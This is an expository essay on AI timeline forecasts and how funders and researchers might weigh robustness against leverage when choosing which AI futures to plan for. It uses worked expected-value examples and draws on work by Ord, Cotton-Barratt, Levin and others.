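# Robustness versus leverage in deciding which AI futures to plan for

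## The planning problem and the spread of AI forecasts

People who want advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to go well have to choose their projects without knowing when it will arrive. Some forecasters expect AI systems to take over AI research in 2027, while others expect comparable milestones near the middle of the century. Projects take time to produce results, and the companies, governments and technical methods that matter in 2027 may not be the ones that matter in 2045. A plan that suits one date can therefore be close to useless at another.

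A foundation in late 2026 might have money for one large programme and two applicants. One proposes to work out in detail how to reduce risk with existing safety techniques. The other proposes to recruit school and university students into the field. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), from the research group Forethought, uses both kinds of work as examples. The first is most valuable if AI soon does all of its own research, and the second is worth much less if that happens by 2027 than if it happens by 2035 or 2045. A student who starts a degree now will finish it around 2030. The foundation can't avoid the choice by waiting for the date to become clearer, since recruiting that begins in 2030 produces graduates in 2034. A researcher choosing this winter between a doctorate and a job on a company's safety team has the same problem, except that she is committing years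 of her life rather than money.

### Terms

*Timelines* are beliefs about when AI will reach a stated level of capability. They are best given as a probability distribution over years, but people mostly quote the median, the year by which the forecaster sees a 50% chance of arrival. In August 2026, Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a 60% chance that AI would reach the group's "Automated Coder" milestone by January 2030, and an 80% chance by January 2035. The milestone is reached when the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Halstead's median fell before 2030, but the median alone doesn't show that he also saw a 20% chance that the milestone would not be reached by January 2035.

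*Transformative AI* is AI capable enough to change civilisation, for example by doubling the rate of technological progress. *Full automation of AI R&D* (research and development), a narrower idea, is the point at which AI systems can do all the research and engineering that produces better AI. It could happen inside one company while most of the economy carries on as before. Planners care about it because the supply of human researchers then no longer limits how fast AI improves.

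*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, and it may be fast or slow. Forethought expects an earlier takeoff to be faster. Better software, better chip designs and more chip production could each create a feedback loop that accelerates AI progress, and the fastest of these loops are probably also the first that AI will run without people. More generally, if each step of improvement is hard and expensive, AI both arrives later and improves more slowly afterwards. The date of takeoff therefore affects estimates of how much warning institutions will get, as well as how many years they have to prepare.

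*AI takeover* means AI systems gaining control of the future against human wishes. Much of the planning literature is about preventing it, but a world that avoids it can still suffer a pandemic, a war between great powers or a seizure of power by a few people.

The word *scenario* here can mean either a single detailed story or one of a set of possible futures. The best-known detailed story is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in 2025. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, said on the podcast AXRP (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that the group wanted the story to be as plausible as it could be at that level of detail. Every added detail makes a story less likely to come true as told, but he thinks the specific hypotheses are worth the loss in likelihood. Other organisations build scenarios in sets. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, began its set by listing 25 parameters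 that might shape the course of AI, much as the UN's climate panel and the oil company Shell start from a catalogue of underlying drivers. A set is more helpful for choosing between plans because its scenarios should together cover everything the planner thinks possible, which a single story can't do.

### Forecasts at the end of 2026

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote that they all now think a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. This milestone, which is close to full automation of AI R&D, is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the best human researchers without AI. They changed their view because of an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR judged that the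 AI company Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times that rate, and guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland and his co-authors published in a hurry and admitted that their modelling might contain errors, but they doubt that any would overturn the main conclusion.

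The same people recently held different views. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, based on about three months of new evidence. Until this update, Kokotajlo, who expects the fastest progress of anyone in the group, gave even odds that the Superhuman AI Researcher, a harder milestone, would arrive before 2029.

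Such swings arise partly because small differences of opinion about the present can shift a forecast by years. A simple model in the group's August update illustrates this. It defines *uplift* as the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers, and assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a constant rate. Kokotajlo's central guesses were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 when the Automated Coder arrives. Uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19) ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. Counted from August 2026, that gives May 2028. With the same doubling time and the same threshold, different estimates of today's uplift give very different dates. If it is 4, the average answer in an internal Anthropic survey whose respondents probably overestimate it, the date moves up to September 2027. If it is 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats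 as something like a lower bound, the date slips to spring 2030.

People also draw different forecasts from METR's estimate. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the November revisions but puts the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, assuming no slowdown.

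Broader panels give much later dates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, the median expert expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2050. The median superforecaster, someone with an outstanding record of predicting world events, said 2047. Both dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the panel's median answer put at 80% likely. Without that condition, the experts' chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly half of 80%, or 40%, so their unconditional median must be later than 2050. The institute also defines AGI strictly, as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful tasks. The panellists forecast when more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists, rather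 than when it would arrive.

Metaculus, a website where volunteers make forecasts, falls between these two. In late July 2026 its users' forecast was October 2032 for the "first general AI system" and August 2028 for an easier question on "weakly general AI". The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in its review of expert forecasts, *Shrinking AGI timelines*, considers the Metaculus definition of AGI both too strict and too loose. The definition includes robotics, which lags behind, so an AI could do most remote jobs without qualifying. It also leaves out the ability to pursue long projects or have new scientific insights, so an AI that qualified might still be unable to help automate research. Metaculus forecasters also seem unusually interested in AI. In 2022, before ChatGPT, another survey put the same definition to 33 superforecasters, whose median answer was only a 25% chance by 2048.

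The forecasts measure different things, so some of the difference between 2027 and 2050 comes from their definitions. The panel's AGI should come after the Superhuman AI Researcher, because an AI that runs a company's research need not be on sale or outdo good lawyers or accountants. How long after depends on takeoff. Halstead wrote in August that, once one allows for AI automating hardware research, a gap of five years or more between the Automated Coder and AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks becomes quite unlikely. Top experts are a higher bar than the 90th percentile, so on his view a research breakthrough in 2027 would bring the panel's AGI by the early 2030s, perhaps with a few years' lag before it was on the market and the panel agreed. The remaining difference of more than a decade is real disagreement about how AI will develop.

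The forecasts also assume different conditions. The AI Futures Project forecasts what happens if progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, leaving out the chance that governments or companies hold it back. A foundation has to plan for what will actually happen, so it should account for that chance, which makes its own dates later than the published ones.

The panel's dates need a correction in the other direction. Its members answered in the spring, well before METR's estimate, and their recent record is poor. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd scored forecasts against the previous 18 months. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most, while AI experts did better but still expected too little. Mostly, only company leaders had been too optimistic, and only slightly. What they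 expected in six months tended to take six to eighteen. This is a good reason to distrust 2050 as it stands, but it is weaker evidence for 2027, because a forecaster can be right about the next model release and wrong about how long the last stretch to full automation takes.

A disagreement about dates matters to the extent that it changes what a planner would do. In the discussion under the August update, Lifland observed that medians of one day and ten days away would call for much the same actions, despite the tenfold ratio. He added that a one-year difference matters more when the dates are half a year and a year and a half away than when both are over a decade away. By that standard the present spread is very awkward for planners, because the earliest dates leave barely enough time to hire a team, while the latest leave enough to educate one and see its members reach senior posts.

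### Two responses, and an example

One response is to look for work that does acceptably well whichever forecast turns out to be right. Mowshowitz leans this way when he warns against plans that need more time than 2027 allows, and against plans that assume the crucial events happen in 2027 and have no fallback if they don't. The other response is to concentrate on the futures where one's work would make the most difference, even if they are not the most likely. The familiar advice to act as if AI will arrive soon is often an example of this second response. Someone who believes AI will probably arrive late can still follow it, if their work would do enough extra good in the early case to make up for the lower odds.

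An invented example, which divides the future by the date when AI R&D is fully automated, helps to keep the two apart. That date falls by the end of 2028 in the *early world*, from 2029 to 2036 in the *middle world*, and after 2036 in the *late world*. Forethought's three scenarios, for 2027, 2035 and 2045, suggest what these worlds might look like. In 2027, the leader is very likely one of today's top American companies, few governments or industries outside software have adopted much AI, and no binding international agreement exists. By 2035, the leader is probably still American but may be a different company or a government project, China has a substantial chance of being ahead, and society has had years to get used to AI at today's level. By 2045, the two countries are about equally likely to lead, and people working on AI safety have had two more decades to build up knowledge and money,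 unless the field has moved out of their reach.

The foundation can pay for one of three plans, which all cost the same. Each figure below is how many percentage points the plan lowers the risk of catastrophe in that world. For example, if the risk in the early world were 30% without any plan, the early-focused plan would lower it to 21%.

| Plan | Early world (by end of 2028) | Middle world (2029–2036) | Late world (after 2036) |
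|---|---|---|---|
| Early-focused | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| Late-focused | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| All-round | 5 | 4 | 5 |

The early-focused plan represents work with existing techniques at today's leading AI companies, such as detailed procedures for testing and supervising their next systems. It still has a little value if AI takes longer because, as Forethought notes, this kind of work builds a community of researchers who can turn to other problems.

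The late-focused plan represents slow investments, such as recruiting students, backing candidates for junior political office who may later hold more influential posts, and helping an AI safety field grow in China. None of these investments matures by 2028, so the plan's payoff in the early world is zero. The foundation cannot delay this work until a long wait looks certain, because the large payoff in the late world depends on starting now.

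The all-round plan comes second in every column. It represents work that is useful fairly soon and doesn't go out of date quickly, such as training government staff to investigate AI accidents.

Real planners don't have figures like these, and they can usually divide their money or change course later, which the example rules out for now. The forecasts matter because the table gives no probabilities for the three worlds. Taken at face value, the AI Futures Project's 2027 falls in the first column, the Metaculus date of October 2032 in the second and the expert panel's 2050 in the third. But the column headings refer to full automation of AI R&D, which might well come before the milestones that the last two dates are for, so both dates should probably shift to the left by some unknown amount.

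## What leverage means and how it combines with probability

The figures in the foundation's table are estimates of *leverage*, which is how much good a given effort does in a scenario if that scenario is the real one. Forethought likewise uses the word for the expected impact of a strategy conditional on a timeline. The early-focused plan's leverage in the early world is the difference between what happens in that world with the plan and without it. This difference is 9 points in the table, and it would still be 9 points if the early world had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening.

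Leverage is also different from how bad a scenario is. Suppose one world carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, and nothing the foundation can fund would bring it below 79%. Another carries a 10% risk, which a good plan would halve. The foundation has five times as much leverage in the second world, even though the first is far more dangerous. The size of the risk sets only an upper limit on leverage, since a plan can't remove more risk than there is. In a world with a 3% risk, no plan can reduce the risk by more than 3 percentage points.

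The total stakes, a third quantity, are what a catastrophe would destroy. They can be enormous even in a world where the foundation can change nothing. Strictly speaking, leverage is the reduction in risk multiplied by the stakes, because averting a catastrophe does more good when the future it saves is better. The table omits this multiplication, so a point of risk reduction counts the same in all three worlds. However, Forethought, which counts improvements to the future as well as reductions in takeover risk, thinks the value of the future varies with the date.

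### Expected values in the example

The expected value of a plan is the sum, over all scenarios, of the scenario's probability times the plan's leverage in it. Write P(s) for the probability of scenario s, and L(A, s) for the leverage of plan A in that scenario. The value of plan A over plan B is then

V(A) − V(B) = Σ P(s) × [L(A, s) − L(B, s)].

Only the differences between plans affect the choice. If all three plans gained two extra points in the late world, the foundation's choice would stay the same, however likely that world was. A scenario can have high leverage and still be irrelevant to a particular decision if every available plan does equally well there.

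The early-focused plan scores 9 points more than the late-focused plan in the early world, 2 fewer in the middle world and 7 fewer in the late world. Weighted by probabilities of 0.25, 0.40 and 0.35, these differences add up to 2.25 − 0.80 − 2.45 = −1.0, so the late-focused plan is ahead by one point. The full results for three sets of probabilities follow.

| Probability of early, middle and late worlds | Early-focused | Late-focused | All-round |
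|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.40, 0.35 | 3.8 | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| One third each | 4.33 | 4.33 | 4.67 |
| 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 5.6 | 3.1 | 4.7 |

Three planners who agreed on every payoff would fund three different plans. Some real disagreements are at least as large as the change from the first row to the last. The AI Futures Project's November view is that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. Someone who accepts that view should give the early world a probability of 50% or more, before allowing for a deliberate slowdown.

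The best plan depends on the probability of the early world. If that probability is p and the middle world stays at 40%, the late world has probability 0.6 − p. The early-focused plan is then worth 8p + 1.8, the late-focused plan 6.8 − 8p, and the all-round plan 4.6 whatever p is. The early-focused plan beats the late-focused one once p passes 31.25%, but the all-round plan is better than both when p is between 27.5% and 35%. The early-focused plan is best only above 35%. At 36%, for example, the foundation should prepare mainly for the early world even though the middle world, at 40%, is more likely.

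The stakes can also change which plan ranks first. In the first row, if averting a catastrophe in the late world did only half as much good as in the other two, the late column of the payoff table would shrink to 0.5, 4 and 2.5, and the plans would score about 3.6, 3.4 and 3.7. The late-focused plan would drop from first to last, even though the forecast and the amount of risk that anyone could remove stayed the same.

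The formula assumes that the probability of each world stays the same whichever plan the foundation picks. That assumption fails for some real proposals, such as a campaign to slow AI down, which is meant to change those probabilities. The formula must then let the probabilities depend on the plan, and how bad each world is matters directly. If the risk were 30% in the early world and 20% in the late one, a campaign that moved 5 percentage points of probability from early to late would cut the overall risk by half a percentage point, without making either world safer.

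### Levin's leverage-weighted distribution

Much career advice uses the probabilities and leaves leverage out. For example, Alex Lawsen, then an adviser at 80,000 Hours, calculated the effect of starting a career six years late in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* (2023). He used a Metaculus forecast that gave a 41% chance of AGI arriving more than six years later and a 9% chance that it already existed. If work done after AGI is worthless, someone who starts six years late keeps 41/91, or 45%, of the value of their career. The delay is worthwhile if it makes them a bit more than twice as effective. Lawsen didn't want anyone to take the forecast at face value, and he thought personal fit mattered more than timelines.

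In a reply to Lawsen, Benjamin Todd pointed out that the calculation treats every year of work before AGI as equally valuable. Todd thought that the AI safety community was growing by at least 40% a year. Early effort to build such a community compounds, and he estimated that a year of labour now was worth 3 to 10 times as much as a year of labour a decade later, all else equal. Lawsen agreed that the model should include this effect but listed other missing effects, some of which favour later work. For instance, people working just before AGI will have a much better idea of what it looks like.

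Trevor Levin explicitly included leverage in the calculation in *Timelines to what?*, a 2026 post for Multiplier, the newsletter of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. He considers a person deciding whether to spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy. The degree would make her 40% more effective from 2029 through 2036 and make no difference after that. Levin works through the decision four times, and the answer changes as he adds more considerations.

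He first assumes that transformative AI arrives at the end of 2033, the median date. Without the degree, she has seven years of work before then. With it, she has five years at 1.4 times the effect, which also comes to seven, so the options tie. When he replaces the single date with a probability distribution, the degree comes out barely ahead.

The third version replaces the arrival date with the dates when people will make the decisions that matter most for how AI turns out. Levin thinks they have probably made some of these decisions already and will make others shortly before or after AI becomes able to threaten human survival. If humanity gets through that period, it will still have to decide what to do with the technology. Levin mostly defers on timelines to the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whose views imply roughly a one-in-four chance that AI R&D is fully automated by September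 2028, and even odds by March 2031. Yet Greenblatt endorsed a distribution of "decision importance" that puts only 15% before 2029 and 40% after 2036.

With these weights the degree wins more clearly. On the simplest reading of the numbers, the student with the degree misses the first 15% but has 1.4 times the effect during the 45% that falls between 2029 and 2036, so she scores 63 (45 × 1.4). Without the degree she scores 60 (15 + 45). The years after 2036 are the same either way.

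In the last version, Levin multiplies each period's importance by an estimate of leverage. He adopts Greenblatt's view that if AI comes soon, fewer people will be working on the problem and planners can aim more precisely. His multipliers are 3 for worlds where AI comes before 2029, 1 for 2029 to 2036, and 1/3 for later worlds. He then rescales the products to add up to 100%.

| Period | Decision importance | Multiplier | Product | Leverage-weighted share |
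|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 45 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 25 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 20 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13.3 | 13% |

Going straight to work is now much better than getting the degree first. Before rescaling, it is worth 45 + 25 + 20 = 90, while studying first is still worth 63. The degree would have to double her effectiveness to break even.

Levin says his multipliers may be totally wrong, since he adapted them crudely from the median answers to a slightly different question in Coefficient Giving's 2024 survey of its staff. He claims only that the arguments for larger ratios seem about as good as those for smaller ones. The verdict on the degree doesn't depend much on the exact values, because any early multiplier above 1.2 is enough to reverse it. The distribution is much more sensitive to them. With multipliers of 1.5, 1, 1 and 2/3,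 the shares are about 24, 27, 21 and 28%, which are too close to give a strong reason to favour any period.

The method also has a mismatch, because Greenblatt's reasons concern worlds in which AI arrives early, while the 15% is the importance of decisions people make before 2029 in any world. Some of those decisions will affect worlds where AI arrives in 2035 or 2040, where the rest of society has years to add its own efforts or undo what was done. For that part of the 15%, a multiplier of 3 is probably too high.

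Levin doesn't rule out taking a master's degree or investing in longer timelines. He suspects that the AI safety field already divides its effort roughly as his weights imply. He also regards a degree as a fairly flexible investment, because it remains useful if the early worlds don't happen. He considers research aimed at a distant date a worse investment, because it is less neglected and requires guessing what AI development will look like by then.

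Levin's calculation gives readers no reason to raise their probability of AI before 2029, because the 44% isn't a forecast. The foundation also shouldn't apply his multipliers to its own table, because its payoffs are already absolute. Levin's example describes the student's effectiveness relative to her own entry-level work, so it needs the multipliers to convert this into an absolute effect. If the foundation multiplied its first set of probabilities by 3, 1 and 1/3 and rescaled them, it would count leverage twice, raising the early-focused plan from 3.8 to 6.4 and lowering the late-focused plan from 4.8 to 2.3.

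### Weighting a scenario and acting as if it were certain

People use leverage in two ways that sound alike. They may give a scenario more weight because effort does more good there, as Levin does, or pick the scenario with the most leverage and plan as though it were sure to happen. In November 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo asked *What considerations influence whether I have more influence over short or long timelines?* He first looked for reasons, besides probability, to "weight towards" plans for one or the other. Two sentences later he wondered whether to be "systematically more inclined to act as if timelines are short". The first approach still counts longer timelines, but a reader could take the second phrase to mean ignoring them.

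Todd used the same expression in his reply to Lawsen, writing that people should act as if timelines are "shorter than they are", but his numbers describe a weighting that still leaves nearly a third of the effort for longer timelines. He thought someone who gave equal odds to short, medium and long timelines might do best to put about 70% of their effort into the short ones and 15% into each of the others. If effort were proportional to probability times leverage, those shares would mean that work aimed at short timelines did nearly five times as much good as work aimed at either of the others.

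Treating something uncertain as settled is often sensible. *How Do Beliefs Simplify Reasoning?*, a paper in epistemology, explains that people aren't completely certain of most ordinary claims, but reasoning as if they were lets them consider far fewer possibilities. A team that has to decide on Monday which safety test to build can't work through three possible worlds every time it makes a decision. Ordinarily, though, this shortcut ignores only a small chance of being wrong. A planner who gives the early world 25% and acts as if it were certain ignores a 75% chance of being wrong.

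A philosophical account of belief supplies a test for when this does no harm. *Can We Do Without Pragmatic Encroachment?* (Weatherson 2005) argues, roughly, that a person believes a claim outright if assuming it to be true would change none of their preferences among the options they really have and take seriously. A planner can apply the same test to a working assumption. If assuming the early world doesn't change the ranking of the available plans, the assumption saves effort and does no harm.

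With probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the foundation passes the test, because its full calculation and the early column alone both rank the early-focused plan first, the all-round plan second and the late-focused plan third. With 0.25, 0.40 and 0.35, it fails, because the shortcut still selects the early-focused plan, which is now the worst of the three and reduces risk by one point less than the late-focused plan. With equal probabilities, the loss is about a third of a point, because the all-round plan is only slightly better than the early-focused one.

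Weatherson restricts the test to options that the person actually has, because almost any assumption can lead to the wrong choice when an option is unusual enough. He imagines a bet on whether a statue will wave back at him through a quantum fluke. If it does, he lives forever in paradise, and if it doesn't, he loses a penny. He ought to take the bet, though anyone who assumed that statues never wave would turn it down. No one offers him such bets, so he can go on assuming that statues stay still.

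Planners do face less extreme options of this kind. Suppose the foundation considers a fourth plan, a sprint that spends its whole endowment by 2028 and stakes its reputation on public warnings that AI will arrive by then. The sprint lowers risk by 10 points in the early world and by 1 in the middle world, but raises it by 4 in the late world, where the foundation has neither money nor credibility left. Anyone who assumes the early world will prefer the sprint, because the next-best plan lowers risk there by only 9 points. With probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for the three worlds, however, the sprint's expected value is 5 + 0.3 − 0.8 = 4.5, which is worse than both the early-focused and all-round plans. The shortcut worked for the first three plans but fails here because the sprint gains a little in the assumed world by giving up a lot in the others. A planner who relies on the shortcut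 needs to redo the full calculation whenever someone proposes spending reserves, damaging relationships or making promises tied to a date.

### How leverage depends on who is acting

Two people who share a forecast and want the same outcome can still be right to plan for different worlds, because the leverage each has in a given world depends on the kind of work they can do. If full automation comes by 2027, Forethought expects a shortage of skilled people rather than money, since there would be little time to start projects and train researchers, making it hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well. Experienced researchers and officials who can begin at once may therefore have the most leverage in short timelines, while a funder trying to reduce the risk of AI takeover may have more if AI arrives closer to 2035.

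In the foundation's table, the 9 points for the early-focused plan depend on the foundation finding people able to do the work. If it can't hire enough of them before 2028, the figure might be 5. At probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the plan's expected value would then drop from 5.6 to 3.6, and the all-round plan, at 4.7, would be the better choice. A team that already had the staff would keep the 9 points and should still choose the early-focused plan on the same forecast.

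Careers differ in the same way. A researcher on the safety team of a leading AI company can change how it tests its next model, but she may have no such access in 2040 if a government project or a Chinese company has taken the lead. A first-year undergraduate can do little before 2028 but might hold a senior post by 2040. A single set of multipliers, such as Levin's 3, 1 and 1/3, can't be right for both. The student would need to replace the 3 with a much smaller number, perhaps below 1, before using his method to decide whether to stay at university.

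## The argument for acting as if timelines are short

The advice to favour scenarios in which AI arrives early grew out of an argument for delaying some work. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Toby Ord asked when people should do different kinds of work against threats to humanity's long-term survival. He used a survey in which the median expert gave even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and he recommended leaving most technical research for later decades. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), Owen Cotton-Barratt worked out how the advice changes if AI might arrive much sooner, and others have since extended his reasoning.

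The argument now has five premises. Early worlds are more neglected than late ones, more predictable, and riskier. Work aimed at early worlds is more useful in late ones than the reverse, and only work for late worlds can wait.

### Ord's case for patience and Cotton-Barratt's models

Ord's main reason for waiting was what he called nearsightedness. Someone who spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safe may then learn that a different part of the problem mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have solved her part anyway. He found it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

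Other work gains from an early start. The sooner a movement corrects its course, or a person acquires skills or political influence, the longer they benefit. Recruits bring in further recruits, and Ord thought an early hour of movement building could well produce a hundred hours of later labour. He was less sure how much weight to give to *serial depth*, the need to do some research in stages that follow one another. He advised building up the field and steering it over the following decade. He favoured early technical research mainly where it served those ends, for example by giving the subject academic credibility.

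Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, compared two problems. In "AI soon", human-level AI arrives within 20 years of 2015, and in "AI later" it arrives in the 50 years after that. Many people will get the chance to work on "AI later", but only those already around can work on "AI soon".

He assumed that nobody knows how hard either problem is, even to within a factor of ten. Each doubling of total effort then adds about the same amount to the chance of success, so one more unit of work is worth an amount proportional to 1/r, where r is all the work the problem receives before its deadline. An extra researcher-year does ten times as much good if it joins 100 others as it does if it joins 1,000. Write p for the probability of facing a problem, and n for how relevant today's work on it will turn out to be. The value of work on the soon problem (S) relative to the later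 one (L) is

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S).

Researchers at the institute guessed each ratio. By their median answers, AI soon was 0.22 times as likely as AI later, today's work on it was 1.5 times as relevant, and the later problem would receive 10 times as much work in total. The product is 3.3, so direct work on AI soon was worth about three times as much as direct work on AI later, even though AI soon was much less likely.

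This direct-work model leaves out any effect of today's work on how much other people do later. Cotton-Barratt's growth model goes to the opposite extreme. In it, the work on each problem grows exponentially out of the work people have already done, so anyone who adds 1% to the total now keeps it 1% higher for good. With the same assumption about returns, that 1% is worth the same whenever the deadline falls, and the amount of future work drops out of the formula. What remains is how large a percentage one unit of work adds today, which depends on the work done so far, h:

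v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S).

The median guess was that people had done three times as much work on the later problem. Multiplying 0.22 by 3 gives 0.66, which makes work on the later problem about one and a half times as valuable as work on the earlier one.

Cotton-Barratt chose models that err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them. He was confident only that neither problem beat the other by several orders of magnitude, and he took the models as weak support for doing more about AI soon. He had few guesses to work with, and they varied enormously. The direct-work model gives 0.12 with the lowest answer to every question and 153 with the highest.

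### Neglectedness

Cotton-Barratt counted the years until 2035 as "soon", which covers the foundation's early world and most of its middle world. His numbers therefore can't be used to choose between those two worlds, though his formula still can. The three worlds have probabilities of 0.25, 0.40 and 0.35, so the early world is a third as likely as the other two together. If today's work is equally relevant to early and later deadlines, the direct-work model favours the early world when later deadlines attract more than three times as much total work as the early one.

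Whether they do depends on how fast the field grows. If the early deadline is 2028, a typical later one is 2035, and work on AI safety grows at a steady rate g, then the total done by 2035 is (1 + g)⁷ times the total done by 2028. Growth of 10% a year makes the ratio 1.9, 25% makes it 4.8, and Todd's estimate of 40% makes it 10.5. The break-even rate is about 17%. Forethought puts the past growth of the effective altruism community, which supplies many of the field's people and much of its money, at 10 to 25% a year, so that community's growth alone could leave the ratio above or below break-even. Governments and companies that take up the problem later would raise the ratio.

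A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum cross-post of Ord's 2014 note made much the same point about neglect. If AI might arrive in 10 or 50 years, and most safety research will happen after the first 20, then one person's share of the total is larger in the 10-year case. Another commenter replied that whoever solves the easy problems first leaves only harder ones to the people who follow, so the effects should cancel out. That is right about the 50-year case, where later researchers would have found the easy results themselves, but not about the 10-year case, where they arrive too late to find anything.

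A more serious difficulty is that r(S) includes everything other people will do for the early world, and they may already be doing a lot. In *Broad Timelines*, an essay from March 2026, Ord argues that governments and civil society should prepare much more for early AI. But he thinks the professionals who already work on AI risk are hedging strongly against it, and may even be betting on it. A commenter disagreed, because much research on problems other than *alignment* (getting AI systems to have the goals their makers intend) is done as if there will be time to use the results. Ord and the commenter may be looking at different parts of the field, and a planner needs to know how much effort already goes into one particular kind of work. Following the advice also weakens the case for it, because doubling early-focused effort halves the value of the next unit.

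### Predictability

Someone preparing for 2028 knows roughly which companies will be ahead, how they train their models and who will be in government. Even Ord, who wants more people to plan for late arrival, stresses how little anyone knows about what these will be in 2035. Nine years before he wrote, there were no large language models. Over another nine, a burst bubble might eliminate today's leading companies, or export controls might push China to build a better chip industry of its own.

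Ryan Greenblatt, whose forecasts Levin used, gives this as one of his reasons for focusing on short timelines. He adds that people think more practically when they work on something close at hand, which he expects to protect them from some biases. The effect may be modest, though. When Cotton-Barratt asked five colleagues how many times more relevant present work is to AI arriving soon than to AI arriving later, their answers ranged from 0.5 to 3, so at least one thought it was less relevant to AI arriving soon.

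Predictability also matters much less for some plans than for others. Ord observed in 2014 that general-purpose resources such as money, political influence and committed people can go to whatever turns out to matter, so nearsightedness about the future hardly affects them. A technique for supervising the AI systems of 2045 is a poor investment because nobody knows what those systems will look like. The foundation's late-focused plan invests mainly in people, who can choose what to work on once they see what 2045 looks like.

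### The level of risk

The usual argument that early worlds are riskier is that an early takeoff would probably be fast, leaving people less time to notice and correct problems. Forethought agrees that risk is quite likely lower if AI comes later, but it sees some reason for doubt because today's methods may be unusually safe. Companies first train their models on human writing, which teaches the models a great deal about human values, and if AI arrives early, these methods were probably enough to build it.

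Surveys do little to settle the matter. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) cites one in which experts on average gave high-level machine intelligence an 18% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, but a single figure can't show how the danger varies with the date of arrival.

If the risk of catastrophe does fall steeply with time, most of it comes from early worlds, even if AI will probably arrive later. Suppose the risk is 30% in the early world, 10% in the middle world and 3% in the late world. If the probabilities of these worlds are 0.25, 0.40 and 0.35, the overall risk is 7.5 + 4 + 1.05 = 12.55%, and the early world accounts for 60% of it. If the three risks are instead 30%, 25% and 20%, the early world accounts for only 31%. Someone who thinks AI will most likely go well, and that the main danger is being caught unprepared, therefore has more reason to concentrate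 on early arrival than someone who expects serious trouble at any date.

These percentages describe where the risk lies, which may differ from where people can reduce it. They can also lead a planner to count neglectedness twice. Early worlds are dangerous partly because people have had less time to work on the problem, and the neglectedness premise already covers that. In Cotton-Barratt's model, a problem that has received little work is both less likely to be solved and more responsive to one more researcher, so a planner who also added a bonus for high risk would count the same neglect again. Only risk from another source, such as a faster takeoff, gives a separate reason to favour early worlds, and only if people can reduce it.

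### Work that carries over

Greenblatt expects work focused on short timelines to transfer pretty well to longer ones, and thinks work for longer timelines tends in practice to transfer less well to short ones. For example, a method that a company can use to supervise its models in 2027 will still be available in 2032, but a student who graduates in 2031 contributes nothing in 2028.

The foundation's table shows this asymmetry only weakly, and with probabilities of 0.25, 0.40 and 0.35 the late-focused plan still scores a point higher. To match it, the early-focused plan would need to score nearly 4 points in the late world instead of 1, and 4 points is about half the score of a plan designed for that world. A community of experienced researchers might keep that much of its value, but detailed procedures for one company's 2027 models probably wouldn't, especially if a different kind of AI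 replaces those models.

Early-focused work can also do harm if AI comes late, apart from any credibility its backers lose when their predicted dates pass. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Broad Timelines* doubted Greenblatt's view that such harm is generally small. The commenter said that Anthropic and others reason that AI could be coming soon, so they should be at the forefront to make it safe, and then they push the forefront forward. Someone replied that AI companies exist to build AGI and would do it with or without that justification. Even if that is true of the companies, it doesn't cover outsiders who fund or support them in the hope of reducing risk, and who could have spent their money and time on something else.

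Greenblatt says that people who focus on short timelines should consider the downsides in longer ones. How much harm they risk depends on what they do. Publishing a better safety test is unlikely to hurt anyone in 2040, but helping a company get ahead in the belief that the race will end soon could look like a serious mistake if the race lasts another 15 years.

### Work that can wait

The last premise is that preparing for short timelines first leaves time to correct a mistake. Someone who prepares for 2028 and turns out to be wrong can then start preparing for 2040, but if they prepare for 2040 and AI arrives in 2028, it is too late to change plans.

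A toy case from 2023 shows why splitting people evenly between an early and a late date favours the late one. Only 500 people will ever work on AI safety, AI will arrive in either 2033 or 2043, each with a probability of 50%, and a central planner in 2023 must divide the work between the two dates. If half the people prepare for each date during the first decade, 2033 gets 2,500 person-years. If AI doesn't arrive then, all 500 people work on 2043 for the next decade, which brings its total to 2,500 + 5,000 = 7,500. The planner can equalise the totals only by putting everyone on 2033 for the first ten years, even though the two dates are equally likely.

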